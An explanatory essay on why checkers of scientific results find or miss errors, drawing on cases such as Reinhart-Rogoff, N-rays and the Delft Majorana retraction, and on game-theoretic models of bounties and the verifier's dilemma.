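# Rewarding the discovery of errors in science and AI evaluation

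## What does a scientist gain or lose by checking someone else's result?

Researchers check one another's results by refereeing manuscripts for journals, rerunning published calculations, repeating experiments and occasionally inspecting a study's raw records. Most of this work brings little money or credit, and a checker (any person, team or AI system that examines someone else's claim) usually earns the same whether or not the claim holds up. Some researchers have therefore asked whether checkers would find more errors if they were rewarded for finding them, and whether they would also raise more false alarms (reported errors that turn out not to be errors).

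A famous mistake in economics came to light without any such reward, and largely by luck. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a short paper on 20 advanced economies. They sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 by each country's ratio of public debt to GDP. They reported that growth averaged roughly 3 to 4% a year when debt was below 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was above. Politicians who wanted to cut spending cited the result. It was the only evidence on how high debt affects growth in Paul Ryan's plan for the 2013 US federal budget, which the House of Representatives passed.

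Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, chose Reinhart and Rogoff's paper for an assignment to recompute a published result, but he could not reproduce its numbers. He told BBC News (2013), in *Reinhart, Rogoff... and Herndon*, that he and his teachers assumed the mistake was his. One of those teachers, Robert Pollin, challenged Herndon for about a month before believing him, according to the Reuters account in the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Reinhart and Rogoff had posted data online without specifying which series, years and methods they had used. In April 2013 they sent Herndon their working spreadsheet, where he found a formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 but stopped at row 44. It left out five of the 20 countries, namely Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.

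The spreadsheet mistake had less effect than its fame suggests. In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put the correct average growth rate for high-debt years at 2.2%. The formula error alone lowers that figure only to 1.9%, whereas two of Reinhart and Rogoff's choices together lower it to 0.3% without any spreadsheet mistake. They left out some early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave every country equal weight however long it spent above the 90% line, so one terrible year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom.

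Reinhart and Rogoff conceded the formula error on the night they received the critique but rejected its other points. In *Responding to Our Critics*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) argued that weighting by country is normal practice, that they had always relied on the median, not the average, and that their fuller 2012 paper already gave 2.3%, almost the same as their critics' figure. In *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, Rogoff (2013) called the error one of "minor quantitative significance" and said the link between high debt and lower growth still stands. Herndon and his professors also find somewhat lower growth at high debt, though no sudden drop. A fair reader could therefore count one error in the paper or three. This matters to anyone who wants to pay for errors, because they need someone other than the checker and the author to confirm that each error is real.

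### Four kinds of check

In peer review, a journal sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who read it and advise the editor. They can catch a study design that cannot answer the paper's question, or a conclusion that does not follow from the results. They normally see only the text, and could not have found a spreadsheet formula that stopped at row 44 from that alone.

Reproduction means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to check the reported numbers. Herndon did this, although his course assignment was called a replication exercise. Reproduction exposes coding slips, copying errors and unreported choices. It cannot reveal bad data, because a wrong entry in the data file gives the same wrong answer when the analysis is rerun.

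A replication repeats the study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. Unlike a rerun of the original numbers, it can show that a result was a fluke of one sample. However, it is a poor way to locate a mistake, and even a sound finding can fail to replicate. A p-value of 0.01 means that, if there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme once in a hundred tries. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) gives published findings with that p-value an expected probability of only 0.40 of reaching significance again, in the same direction, in a new study of the same size. Such a replication is therefore more likely to fail than to succeed, and a failure by itself does not confirm an error.

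An audit checks whether the records behind a paper, such as individual patient data or raw measurements, are genuine and match what the paper reports. In 2021 editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* reported on the patient data from 153 clinical trials submitted to the journal. They found false data in 44% of the trials and fabricated data in 26%, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026). A referee with only the manuscripts' summary tables would have had much less evidence to judge by. Audits can miss plausible data invented by a careful fabricator, and genuine records can still come from a badly designed trial.

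### Looking, reporting and publishing

For any of these checks to correct the record, someone has to look for faults and report what they find, and the report has to be published. Incentives can fail at each step separately.

The economist Dean Baker asked Reinhart for the data behind the debt paper in 2010, three years before Herndon wrote to her. She did not answer, and Baker's check went no further. Rogoff later said that Baker's email had been insulting and that he and Reinhart had already posted more data than the journal then required. Herndon looked at the paper because of a course requirement, and two professors backed his report. The paper was so well known that the press covered his draft working paper within days. A referee who finds a fault reports it to the editor and the authors. If the journal rejects the paper, the authors can send it elsewhere without any reader learning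 of the fault.

The retraction rate greatly understates how often papers contain errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes in a review of this literature that journals retract at most a few papers in every thousand. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* (2025) describes a close examination of 50 unretracted clinical trials, in which researchers found mathematical or factual discrepancies in 24. The two figures measure different things, since most discrepancies do not call for a retraction.

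### The checker's balance sheet

The most obvious loss is time. Herndon worked on one set of averages for a semester and had no answer until he received the spreadsheet. Checking many papers takes far longer. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* describes extracting baseline data from large numbers of trials as extremely time-consuming and therefore rarely done.

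Reproducing or auditing a result also requires data and code that usually only its authors hold, and they have little reason to share this material with someone who may embarrass them. By August 2024 the ERROR project, which pays researchers to find mistakes in psychology papers, had secured author consent for only 17 of its 134 selected papers, according to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024). Some authors no longer had the data, and some cited legal obstacles. Journals have more leverage because they can ask while the author is still seeking publication. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes a nine-month exercise in which *Anaesthesia* requested patient data and statistical code for every randomised trial it sent to referees. Nobody had previously measured how often a journal could obtain such material at that stage.

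Checking someone else's result also earns a scientist little credit, because universities hire and promote largely on grants, publication counts and citations. *Perspectives on scientific error* (van Ravenzwaaij, Bakker and colleagues, 2023) follows a fictional researcher, Riley, through a career built on those rewards. Riley picks an easy variation on a well-known study because it should be publishable, and doesn't notice a bug and several slips in data collection. The journal sends the manuscript to the original study's author, who is pleased to see his theory confirmed. Riley never posts the data, since the journal does not ask for them. Nobody ever discovers the mistakes, and although no one in the story is dishonest, no one would gain by looking for them.

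Published replications are rare in computing education research. They made up 54 of 2,269 papers (2.38%) in five leading venues between 2009 and 2018. *Revisiting the Replication Study Design Used in Computing Education Research* (2026) extends the count to 2019–2025, when replications made up 63 of 2,516 papers (2.50%), despite years of discussion about rigour. Many researchers who answered the accompanying survey carry out replications in their teaching and research but have serious difficulty publishing them. Part of the shortage in this field therefore comes from obstacles to publication rather than a lack of researchers willing to check results.

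*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026), which covers research on how people deal with passwords, warnings and similar tools, lists 24 replication papers. Eight of them had at least one author from the original study. Scientists who replicate their own work already know the method and have the materials, which makes the work easier, but they also have the most to lose if the finding does not hold.

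Finally, checkers risk offending the people whose work they check. Those with the technical skill to check a paper are often doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and the Nature article points out that they may put their careers at risk by casting doubt on senior colleagues. Reinhart and Rogoff first thanked Herndon and his professors for their careful attention, but nine days later they wrote that they resented an attempt to impugn their integrity. By October Rogoff was accusing the three critics of misrepresentation and selective omission. Nine months after the check was released, Pollin (2014) had to defend it in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*. New Humanist magazine reports a more serious consequence for other critics, a lawsuit against the researchers who run Data Colada, a blog that examines suspect studies.

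Herndon gained a lot from his check. A class assignment led to his first academic publication and an invitation to the television programme *The Colbert Report*, as Business Insider reported at the time. He owed this to the prominence of the paper he checked. A student who finds the same formula error in a paper that few people have read spends similar hours, waits as long for the data and writes the same awkward letter to a professor, but can expect almost nothing in return. Famous cases are a poor guide to the usual reward, because checks that lead nowhere do not become famous.

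### How many errors unpaid reviewers find

Peer review is the one check that nearly every journal article undergoes, and reviewers mostly do it without training or reward, as *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015) observes. The share of errors that reviewers catch is hard to measure in ordinary manuscripts because nobody knows how many errors they contain. Experimenters therefore secretly plant known errors in manuscripts and count how many the reviewers report.

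Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned reports. Reviewers commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. The trial also tested two reforms by hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports, which put their own reputations a little at stake. The group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1, and the differences were not statistically significant. One group did not know it was in a study, and this made no detectable difference either.

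Ten years later, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported on a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Each reviewer was due to receive three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Individual reviewers can fall well below such averages. In an experiment with nine errors, nearly a quarter of reviewers found one or none, according to *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (2026).

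An individual reviewer therefore finds between a quarter and a third of the serious faults. Three reviewers find more, but not three times as many. If each found 30% of the errors independently, together they would find about 66% (1 − 0.7³). The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same conspicuous faults. In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how the trial assigned patients to treatments.

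Training helped a little. Schroter and colleagues had randomly assigned reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught package or no training. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* (2023), a systematic review of ten trials, cites one trial on error detection, with 418 reviewers. Those with training found 3.25 of nine errors, and those without found 2.7. Cochrane's reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as low. The gain had disappeared six months later, according to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes reform of scientific publishing. Trained reviewers spent no more time on a manuscript than untrained ones, but they were more likely to recommend rejection.

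That last result would be easier to interpret if the experiments had counted false alarms. They mainly measured how many planted errors reviewers found and the quality of the reports, so a reviewer who also objected to several sound passages would have scored no worse on the count of errors. The totals may also understate how many errors reviewers can see. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers who recommended rejection found more errors than those who did not, perhaps because the errors persuaded them. But editors want a recommendation, and a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws can already give one, so there is no reward for spending more hours listing the other seven.

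The two trials changed what reviewers knew about the authors, whether reviewers signed their reviews, and how much instruction they received, but error detection barely changed. Reviewers could have lacked skill, since a short course does not turn a reviewer into a statistician. They could also have lacked motivation, since neither trial varied what a reviewer would gain by finding another error.

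## How does the wish to publish lead researchers to explain errors away?

Researchers decide how hard to check a result before any referee or rival sees it. When a number disappoints them, they go back to the code, the apparatus and the raw records, and they usually stop once they find something wrong. They seldom check a number they hoped for as thoroughly. If something about it later looks odd, they can blame the instrument or discard the odd points as outliers, and if a critic fails to reproduce it, they can blame the critic's lack of skill.

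Researchers can distort a body of research without lying if they catch more of the errors behind unwelcome results than behind welcome ones. Suppose 200 teams study a treatment that does nothing, and each makes one coding slip. Half the slips make the treatment look helpful and half make it look harmful. If the teams catch 30% of each kind, 70 false benefits and 70 false harms survive, and they cancel out in an average of the studies. But if the teams hope the treatment works, they might catch only 10% of the slips that make it look helpful and 50% of those that make it look harmful. Then 90 false benefits survive against 50 false harms. The teams have corrected 60 slips in both cases, but in the second the average favours a useless treatment.

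*Blind Analysis as a Correction for Confirmatory Bias* (2017) describes what psychologists call disconfirmation bias, in which people check results leniently if they like or expect them and strictly if they don't. The statistician Andrew Gelman had to tell readers to treat the crucial section of one of his papers as wrong because of a coding error. Coding errors often produce ridiculous numbers, which prompt the programmer to look for the mistake, but the numbers in his paper "seemed perfectly reasonable", he told Nuzzo (2015), in *Fooling Ourselves*.

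Gelman's explanation concerns what he expected, not what he wanted. A researcher may expect a dull result but hope for a spectacular one. The wish to publish affects only what researchers hope to find, so evidence that people check surprising results more carefully does not by itself show that careers or journals are to blame.

### How unequal is the checking?

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested the effect of expectation on 1,036 applicants for research posts at the World Bank. Each applicant read the results of six trials in which matching lessons to pupils' level had raised test scores, and then analysed data from an invented trial of the same kind. An accompanying guide explained that the number 99 marked a missing score. In the first question, treating 99 as a real score made the programme appear to harm pupils for a random half of the applicants, and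 to produce the expected benefit for the other half. A second question, on data from another state, reversed the two results. Applicants who removed the 99s found almost no effect in either state.

Among applicants who had shown that they could run a regression, 7.8% of those who saw the expected benefit spotted the problem at the first question. In the comparison that Ferman and Finamor had registered in advance, the rate was about one percentage point higher for those who saw the unexpected harm, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.61). They later realized that the second question also provided usable evidence. Combining the two questions gave a gap of 1.4 points (p = 0.051), the basis for their headline claim that people are almost 20% more likely to detect an error when it gives an unexpected result.

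The relative figure is correct but makes the effect look larger than it is. Out of 100 errors that produce expected results, about 92 would survive, compared with about 91 out of 100 that produce unexpected ones. In the invented example, the numbers were 90 and 50. The applicants also had no reason to want the programme to work, since they were competing for a job and the right answer counted. Ferman and Finamor conjecture that the finding extends from expected results to favourable ones.

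An experiment on referees found a wider gap. In 2008 and 2009 a team that included the orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold sent reviewers at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a fabricated trial of antibiotics. In one version, one regimen prevented infection better than the other; in the other version, the two did equally well. The methods sections were identical, and the team had planted five errors in each manuscript, as Science News' *Journal bias* reports. The 210 reviewers who replied found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the version with no difference. They also rated the positive version's methods more highly, and 97.3% of them recommended publishing it, while 80.0% recommended publishing the other. At one of the journals, 98% recommended the positive version and 71% the other, according to Science News' *Reviewers prefer positive findings*.

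On these figures, if each version had 100 errors, reviewers would miss about 92 in the positive paper and 83 in the other. The reviewers had nothing to gain from a better antibiotic regimen, so the wish to publish their own work cannot explain the difference. Some may have disliked the paper first and then looked for reasons to reject it, which would also fit the *BMJ* trial, where reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors. Still, a researcher who knows that reviewers are less critical of positive findings has good reason to hope for one and little reason to look for an error that would overturn it.

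Scientists at work behave somewhat better than either experiment suggests. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar sat in on the weekly meetings of three leading molecular biology laboratories, and Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues (2004) analysed 12 of the meetings in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind*. The biologists discussed 417 results, of which 223 contradicted their predictions. They first blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these. However, they followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 recurred. They then offered a theoretical explanation for 51 of the recurring results and still blamed the method for the other 33.

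The biologists said in interviews that they suspected the method first because methods often fail. That is sensible, and repeating the experiments protected them from throwing away a real discovery. The other 194 results are more worrying because they came from the same fallible methods. They agreed with the predictions, so the biologists usually went straight on to the next experiment, and nobody knows how many of these results were wrong.

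### N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after the city. He detected them mainly by having an observer sit in a dark room and judge whether a tiny spark or a faintly glowing screen had become slightly brighter.

Other people soon reported seeing N-rays too. Augustin Charpentier, also at Nancy, believed that the human body gave them off, even after death. MIT Libraries (2011) counts nearly 300 articles by 1906, whereas The Spectator (1907) counts 176 original papers from 1903 to 1906. Neither figure counts independent confirmations, because one enthusiast could write many papers and some authors were critics. The historian Mary Jo Nye later counted at least 40 people who claimed to have seen the rays. Several worked alongside Blondlot and had learned the technique from him, so the number of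 independent witnesses was smaller.

Physicists who confirmed Blondlot's finding published quickly and shared in what looked like the next great discovery after X-rays and radioactivity. Blondlot received a gold medal, according to The Spectator. Physicists who saw nothing had a harder time, because believers could always reply that their eyes were not sensitive enough.

Robert Wood, an American physicist, went to Nancy in 1904 to see the experiments for himself. By one account, the Berlin physicist Heinrich Rubens urged him to go because Blondlot had answered Rubens's own questions so courteously that Rubens felt awkward about exposing him. Wood described the visit in a letter to *Nature*, which Skeptic magazine and Kook Science's *N ray* both reprint. He could see no change in the spark when something blocked the rays, and his hosts blamed his eyes. He then moved his hand in and out of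 the beam in the dark and asked them to say, from the brightness of the screen, when it was there, but they never got it right.

Blondlot next showed Wood how an aluminium prism spread the rays into a spectrum, with peaks at fixed positions. Wood quietly took the prism away, and Blondlot went on finding the peaks in the same places. Wood then asked his hosts to judge from the screen which way round he had set the prism. They were wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. He then replaced a steel file that supposedly emitted N-rays with a piece of wood, and the observer still reported the effect.

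These tests showed that the sightings depended on what the observer believed was in the apparatus. Honest perceptual error is enough to explain that, since anyone judging a barely visible light in a dark room is liable to see what they expect. Rewards for publishing could also have contributed, but they don't explain well why the confirmations were mostly French, since a physicist in Berlin or London could also have earned a quick paper by confirming the rays. The American Physical Society's *September 1904* points to national pride, though direct training by Blondlot's circle could have had the same effect.

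Exposing N-rays also brought rewards, at least for Wood. French and German journals published translations of his letter within months, and physicists still tell the story. Unlike a junior physicist at Nancy, he could try the trick with the prism without risking a post in France or having to face French colleagues the next morning.

### The charge of the electron

Richard Feynman gave the best-known account of scientists explaining away good data. Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops move between metal plates, and published his refined value in 1913. The value was slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In a passage quoted in SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021), Feynman claims that later values were each a little higher than the last, until they settled at the right one. He says this happened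 because physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a reason to reject it, and looked less hard when their number was close to his.

The published values from the first 16 years do not creep upwards. The table gives figures collected by SciPython, in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The last column shows each value's shortfall from today's figure of 1.6022, divided by the error its author stated.

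| Year | Author | Method | Value | Stated error | Shortfall ÷ stated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.592 | 0.0030 | 3.4 |
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drop | 1.592 | 0.0032 | 3.2 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-ray | 1.5924 | 0.0023 | 4.3 |
| 1929 | Birge | Review | 1.5911 | 0.0016 | 6.9 |

The accepted value stayed at Millikan's figure and then fell slightly, while the stated error shrank. In the same year as Birge's review, the physicist Erik Bäcklin published an X-ray value of about 1.599, which closed about two thirds of the gap to today's value. By the mid-1930s X-ray measurements were giving values close to today's, and new measurements of the viscosity of air had explained Millikan's mistake. The values therefore stayed nearly level and then jumped, rather than climbing slowly as Feynman described.

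Unequal checking could help to explain why published values of the electron's charge changed so little for so long, but there are also more ordinary reasons. Millikan claimed an error of only 0.2%, and other experiments did not improve on it until a decade later, as the historian Gerald Holton told APS. With few comparable measurements, researchers had little to explain away. Anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with the same figure for the viscosity of air would have repeated Millikan's error, however carefully they worked.

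Wadlund's value is the most suspicious entry. His method did not depend on falling oil drops, yet his result matched Millikan's and was more than four times his stated error away from the true value. This is what we would expect if he kept looking for faults until he agreed with Millikan and then stopped, but an honest measurement could also have given the same result by bad luck. Only his notebooks could show which happened.

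Researchers had plenty to gain by proving Millikan wrong, especially after he won the Nobel Prize in 1923. Felix Ehrenhaft of the University of Vienna spent years trying. He claimed to have measured charges smaller than the electron's on small metal particles, but most physicists sided with Millikan, who was right on that point. The failure of Ehrenhaft's challenge gave physicists an honest reason to trust Millikan's figure, apart from any wish to please editors. The published series is at most evidence that physicists deferred to a famous measurement, and nothing in it ties the delay to publication.

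### The Delft Majorana paper

The Delft case is much better documented, because outside experts saw the data that the researchers had left out. In 2018 *Nature* published *Quantized Majorana conductance*, by Hao Zhang, Leo Kouwenhoven and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and elsewhere. They claimed strong evidence for Majorana states, unusual collective states of electrons that theorists expected at the ends of a tiny superconducting wire. Microsoft supported the work because it hoped to build quantum computers from such states.

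A wire with a Majorana state should have a conductance of exactly 2e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant. The conductance should stay at that value, forming a plateau, while experimenters vary the magnetic field and the voltages on two control electrodes, called gates. With more ordinary electron states, the conductance can also pass through 2e²/h as it changes.

Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, who had both worked in Kouwenhoven's group, asked for the raw measurements behind the paper. QuTech, the Delft institute where the group worked, reports in *Retracted Majorana papers* that the two found that the data they received did not match the published figures and told the authors, and that the university opened an integrity investigation in April 2020. The university then asked four outside physicists for an opinion, and the authors gave them a large set of measurements,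 much of it unpublished. The authors retracted the paper in March 2021 and released the raw data. Their *Retraction Note* says that, over the full range, points fall outside the error bars and the claim no longer stands.

In *Nature paper “Quantized Majorana conductance” Report from independent experts*, Brouwer, Ensslin and colleagues describe five runs from the same period in which the conductance reached the target as the magnetic field rose. In four of them, it peaked once and then fell. The Nature paper showed the fifth, in which the conductance dipped and then returned to the target, so that it seemed to stay there. Brouwer and colleagues attribute the return to a charge jump, a shift of stray charge near the wire that in effect resets the device. Other runs peaked anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the target, and the Nature paper did not mention them.

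Another graph showed how conductance changed with the voltage on one gate. The authors had cut out part of this curve and closed the gap without telling readers. The experts agreed with them that the cut made little difference. The experts were more concerned that the authors had left out similar runs in which the conductance was just as stable at 1.25 times the target, since those runs suggested that the target value was not special. A third graph ended exactly where the curve crossed the target, though in the full data the curve continued up to 1.7 times that value. Zhang explained that he had ended the graph there because a charge jump at that point changed the measurement conditions.

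The most telling evidence emerged by accident, when the team rechecked their work and discovered that they had calibrated the conductance wrongly. Their best plateau was actually at 1.1 times the target, and the experts thought the team probably would not have picked it out with the right calibration. The researchers had seen the plateau where they believed it should be, just as Blondlot had seen his spectrum without the prism.

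The team had a respectable reason for searching this way. The wires were unstable, and a failure caused by a bad wire isn't evidence against the theory. By the time of publication the team had made more than 60 devices and measured 11 extensively, and two behaved as hoped. The team could put aside each disappointing device as a manufacturing problem, and often that was probably true. But a team that works like this never has to treat its failures as evidence against the idea.

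Brouwer and colleagues found no fabrication and no evidence of intent. They thought it most plausible that the authors were "caught up in the excitement of the moment" and had fooled themselves. myScience's *Negligence in Nature article on Quantized Majorana conductance* reports that the university's board judged Zhang and Kouwenhoven partly negligent and partly culpably negligent, but found that they had not violated scientific integrity. The experts relied on documents and conversations with the two men, and such evidence could not have ruled out intent or measured ambition.

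The authors connected the omissions to publishing when they spoke to the experts. They said that they had naturally chosen their best data, and that they would have shown the complications in a longer paper, but journals like *Nature* do not give space for that. This is closer to direct evidence of an incentive than anything in the other two cases. However, the authors gave this explanation after the event and had an interest in it, and a lack of space does not explain which of five runs they chose to publish.

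Nobody inside the group stood to gain by showing that the plateau was an artefact. Frolov and Mourik knew the field and could expect some credit for the discovery, but it also harmed Frolov. In Gizmodo's *How Microsoft's Quantum Boast Went Bust*, he said that his grant proposal was rejected in January 2021 because a reviewer considered the experimental technique, which he also used, discredited.

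A similar case arose in Copenhagen, where a group also supported by Microsoft published a related Majorana paper in *Science*. An expert panel examined the paper and found no misconduct, but said the authors should have been more forthright about how few of their devices had worked, according to Retraction Watch's *Science 'Majorana' particle paper earns another editor's note* (2024). Charles Marcus, who led the work, replied that the remark was out of context and not one of the panel's conclusions. Scientific American quotes the panel as saying that difficult data selection is, for now, a fact of life in all such searches. A technical problem shared across the field therefore explains part of what happened at Delft, regardless of the rewards for publishing.

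### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration had a far more spectacular result than a Majorana plateau. Its detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy recorded neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away. They seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. If correct, this result would contradict Einstein's special theory of relativity.

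The team had already spent months looking for a mistake and had used a blind analysis, in which researchers hide the final answer from themselves until they have settled every step of the calculation. This removes the temptation to stop checking once the answer looks right. The blind analysis could not help here because the fault was in the equipment. The team then published its measurements, declined to offer a theory and asked other physicists to find the error. Some members were uneasy enough to keep their names off the first version of the paper.

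A repeat in the autumn with much shorter pulses of neutrinos gave the same early arrival. In February 2012 the collaboration announced that it had found two faults. An optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal to the detector's main clock was badly connected, which made the neutrinos seem early by roughly the amount observed. The clock also ran at a slightly wrong rate, which had the opposite effect. OPERA's own members found the loose fibre, although the public appeal had been to outsiders. But other groups at Gran Sasso helped to settle the matter. One detector had recorded cosmic-ray particles that also crossed OPERA, and comparing the two sets of times showed when OPERA's clock had shifted. A rival experiment, ICARUS, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found that they travelled at the speed of light.

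The Delft group wanted to publish its result and also expected it to be true. OPERA's result would have made its discoverers famous, but hardly any physicist expected it to be true, and the team checked it hard. This suggests that expectation matters more than the wish to publish. The OPERA team may also have had a stronger incentive to check, since being wrong about relativity in front of the world's press would have hurt its reputation, and ICARUS could expose the mistake within months. The Delft group faced no such quick test, because few other laboratories could make comparable wires. We can't tell from one case which explanation is right.

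OPERA's spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and its physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned in March 2012 after a motion of no confidence divided the collaboration but failed to remove them. Critics within the team thought they had gone public before finishing basic checks of the equipment, and there were older tensions too, so their colleagues were not simply punishing them for openness. But the two had published an anomaly they could not explain, asked for help and reported the embarrassing cause when their team found it. They would probably have kept their posts if they had said nothing until someone tightened the fibre.

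## Why would a checker on a fixed fee stop looking?

Suppose a journal pays a statistician a fixed fee of 500 to check a paper, regardless of what she finds. She earns the same whether she spends two days working through the data and code or skims the paper for ten minutes and writes that it looks sound. If the paper has no errors, the two reports may be identical. Unpaid peer review works the same way, with a fee of zero. A checker earns a bounty only for an error that a neutral third party has confirmed.

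### When a careful check pays

Let c be the extra cost of checking carefully, which is mostly the value of the checker's time. Let p be the probability that the paper contains an error, d the probability that a careful check finds it, and B the bounty. Careful checking pays only if the bounty the checker can expect is larger than the cost:

p × d × B > c

If a careful check costs 400 and finds 60% of errors, and one paper in ten contains an error, the checker has a 6% chance of earning the bounty. The bounty must therefore exceed 400 ÷ 0.06, or about 6,667, for the checker to profit on average.

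The careless checker also receives the fixed fee, so the fee does not appear in this condition. Raising it from 500 to 1,000 may attract more checkers, but it gives none of them a reason to look harder.

The calculation assumes that a careless check finds nothing. If a quick skim would catch 20% of errors, careful work adds only 40 percentage points, and the bounty must exceed 10,000. The calculation also assumes that checkers care only about money. Many referees would be ashamed to miss a serious mistake, or enjoy finding one, so they have a reason to check carefully even without a bounty. These motives help to explain why the *BMJ* reviewers found more than a quarter of the major planted errors without being paid.

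Bounties also make a checker's income irregular. Someone who carefully checks 20 papers on these terms spends 8,000 worth of time and has a 29% chance of earning no bounty. A student or a freelance statistician may not be able to take that risk, so in practice the bounty would have to be higher than 6,667.

### Why errors come back

An author who expects a careful check has a good reason to check the paper first. As authors become more careful, checkers find fewer errors, and the same bounty no longer makes their work worthwhile. The table keeps the cost at 400 and the detection rate at 60%.

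| Share of papers with an error | Smallest bounty that makes care pay | Careful checks per bounty earned |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,667 | 4 |
| 10% | 6,667 | 17 |
| 2% | 33,333 | 83 |
| 1% | 66,667 | 167 |

If a journal offers a bounty of 10,000, careful checking pays when 10% of papers have errors, but not once authors have cut that share to 2%. Checkers then stop looking, authors notice that nobody is catching errors, and errors increase until checking pays again. The two sides can balance when the share of papers with errors, p, equals c ÷ (d × B), which is about 6.7% for this bounty. A larger bounty lowers this share, but no finite bounty brings it to zero.

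*Above a Swamp* (Kiri, Lacetera and Zirulia, 2015) models this interaction as a game between a scientist and a colleague. The scientist chooses between careful and careless work. Careful work takes more effort and always produces a reliable paper, while careless work does so only some of the time. The colleague cannot see which the scientist chose, and decides whether to spend effort on checking. A check always reveals whether the paper is reliable. The scientist gets the full value of the publication unless the colleague exposes it as unreliable, and then gets nothing from it. The colleague gains only by exposing an unreliable paper. Neither cares whether the finding is positive or negative.

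The outcome of the game depends on how much the colleague gains by exposing a bad paper. Suppose careless work goes wrong 30% of the time and a check costs 400. If exposing a bad paper is worth less than 1,333 to her, she never checks, even when she is sure the scientist was careless, so he is always careless and every bad paper survives. If it is worth more, he is careful some of the time and she checks some of the time, so some bad papers still survive. The payoffs imply that the share of bad papers is then the cost of a check divided by the reward, which is 5% for a reward of 8,000 and 2.5% for 16,000.

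The first outcome has the most bad papers, but nobody finds them. A field without public corrections may therefore contain more bad papers than one full of disputes, and Kiri and colleagues advise investors to consider this when looking for promising science.

In the model, relaxing the pressure to publish, as many critics want universities to do, also leaves the share of bad papers unchanged. When a publication is worth less, an author has less to lose from exposure and is more tempted to cut corners. Colleagues respond by checking more often, which offsets the added temptation and catches more of the bad papers. If a publication is worth half as much, colleagues check twice as often. Raising the reward for exposing bad papers, or making papers easier to check, does reduce the share of bad papers.

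However, when checking is easier, a scientist who expects scrutiny may drop a project he would find worthwhile only if he could do it carelessly. Some of these projects might have been valuable to everyone else. For this reason, Kiri and colleagues suggest that some protection of an author's data, perhaps temporary, could be sensible.

Adding checkers can also reduce checking. If two colleagues must share the credit for exposing a bad paper, each has less to gain than a single colleague would, and both checking and careful work become less common. In a small field, two scientists who regularly encounter each other's work may tacitly agree not to check it. If a prestigious journal certifies that its papers are reliable, colleagues may stop checking for themselves. Kiri and colleagues propose ways to test predictions like these against citation records, but do not carry out the tests.

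Rewarding colleagues for confirming sound papers, as well as for finding errors, can eliminate bad papers from the game altogether. If the reward makes up for the effort of checking, colleagues will check even when they expect to find nothing, and an author with enough to lose will then always work carefully. But this result depends on the assumption that anyone who reports a confirmation has really done the work. If a colleague can write "confirmed" after a ten-minute skim, the reward becomes another fixed fee that they receive whether or not they check properly.

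### The verifier's dilemma

Computer scientists found the same problem in cryptocurrencies. A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. On Ethereum, one of the largest, computers called miners competed to add the next block of transactions and earn a reward. They were also supposed to check the blocks that others added, but earned nothing for checking.

*Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) describes the verifier's dilemma that each miner faced. Checking every block took time that a miner could have spent competing to add the next one, but a miner who skipped the checks might build on an invalid block, which other miners would reject along with everything added to it. Skipping is safest when nearly all blocks are valid, so miners have the least reason to check when the system is most secure.

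Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame miners who skipped checks for a split in the Bitcoin record on 4 July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the whole network. A real failure is better evidence than a model alone, but miners racing for a reward lose more by stopping to check than a referee with a month's deadline does.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the dilemma in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*. They study a market in which a customer pays strangers to train an AI model and pays other strangers to check the work by repeating part of it. If checkers can report only "success" or "fail", and honest checking costs them anything, no payment rule can make it best for both trainer and checker to always be honest, because a checker who is certain the trainer is honest does better by reporting success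 without looking. The proof still allows both sides to be honest some of the time, as in the game between the scientist and the colleague.

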